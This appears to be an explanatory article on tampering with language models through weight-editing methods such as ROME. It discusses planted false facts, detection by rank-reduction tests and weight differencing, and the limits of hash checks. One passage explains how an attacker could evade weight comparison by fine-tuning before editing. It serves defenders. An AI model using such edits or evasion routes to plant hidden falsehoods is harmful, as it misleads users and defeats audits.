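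Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts without erasing them. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, later layers attend too strongly to it, and the original fact no longer reaches the answer. When the researchers blocked the same weights during editing, the share of successful edits fell from 98% to 38%. Suppression could also explain why edits rarely change related facts, since the model keeps most of its original knowledge.

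Wen and Zhang's models named Intel instead of going back to Microsoft. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning isn't aimed at the edit, so it can weaken the planted answer without restoring the old one. Holmov and colleagues, by contrast, chose their weights specifically to bring the old answers back.

A defender can't yet rely on any of these repairs. Holmov and colleagues' method requires the defender to know which layer was edited and to have example edits made with the same editing technique. They also didn't test it on AlphaEdit. A repair that restores four out of five answers may still leave the clinic's false dose in place.

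Youssef and colleagues also suggest a simpler warning sign. They deleted between 0 and 15 of the largest parts of a matrix and counted how many different continuations a model gave for the same unrelated text. GPT-J gave an average of 1.37 with its original weights and 2.46 with edited ones. For Llama 3, the figures were 1.36 and 1.84. They report averages rather than the test's false-alarm rate, so the test isn't ready to screen thousands of models on a sharing site.

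### Why good test scores don't clear a model

An operator who tests a downloaded model on general knowledge and mathematics may find serious damage but miss tampering by a careful attacker, who changes very little. When Mao and colleagues used ROME to try to make Llama3-8B give unsafe answers, none of four general scores fell by more than 0.7 points.

If a model knows a million facts and an attacker changes one, a test of 1,000 facts picked at random has a 0.1% chance of including it. Even if the test included it, the score would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 questions and a score near 62%, the random choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.5 points, so nobody who compared the result with a published score would notice the change.

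Learned trust in the clinic could affect many more answers without lowering the model's score on general tests, because those tests rarely attribute claims to a named clinic. An auditor would have to run the tests of deference instead, and try many names because he wouldn't know which source the attacker favoured. If he tried 500 names, and each had a 5% chance of looking suspicious by accident, he should expect about 25 false alarms. He could then retest the flagged names with new claims, which should clear most of the false alarms.

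### Checking where a model came from

An operator can avoid some of this work by checking that a model file comes from the developer it names. The cryptographic hashes that NIST recommends for training data also work for model files. If the file's hash matches the one the developer published, the operator almost certainly has an exact copy of the developer's file. A digital signature also shows that whoever holds the developer's private key approved the file.

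The operator has to get the hash or the key from the model's real publisher. If Huynh and Hardouin had posted a hash on the page where they shared their edited GPT-J under a lookalike name, it would have matched their file.

Even a genuine match doesn't rule out tampering before the developer published the file. If poisoned documents got into the training data or an insider changed the weights, the developer would publish and sign the altered model like any other. The check also doesn't cover system prompts, web pages or memories that reach the model later.

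A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering either, because people often fine-tune open models or round their weights to save memory, and both change the hash. If the original is public and the copy has had no other changes, the operator can subtract one set of weights from the other. A ROME edit would then be easy to spot, because it changes only one matrix and the difference is one column multiplied by one row.

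An attacker could hide that difference by fine-tuning the whole model after the edit, though this might erase the edit. The attacker could instead fine-tune first and edit afterwards. To find the edit, the operator would then need either the fine-tuned version from just before it, which only the attacker has, or a method like Youssef and colleagues' that works without the original weights. Someone who uses a model only through a company's website can't check the model's files and has to rely on the company to do so.
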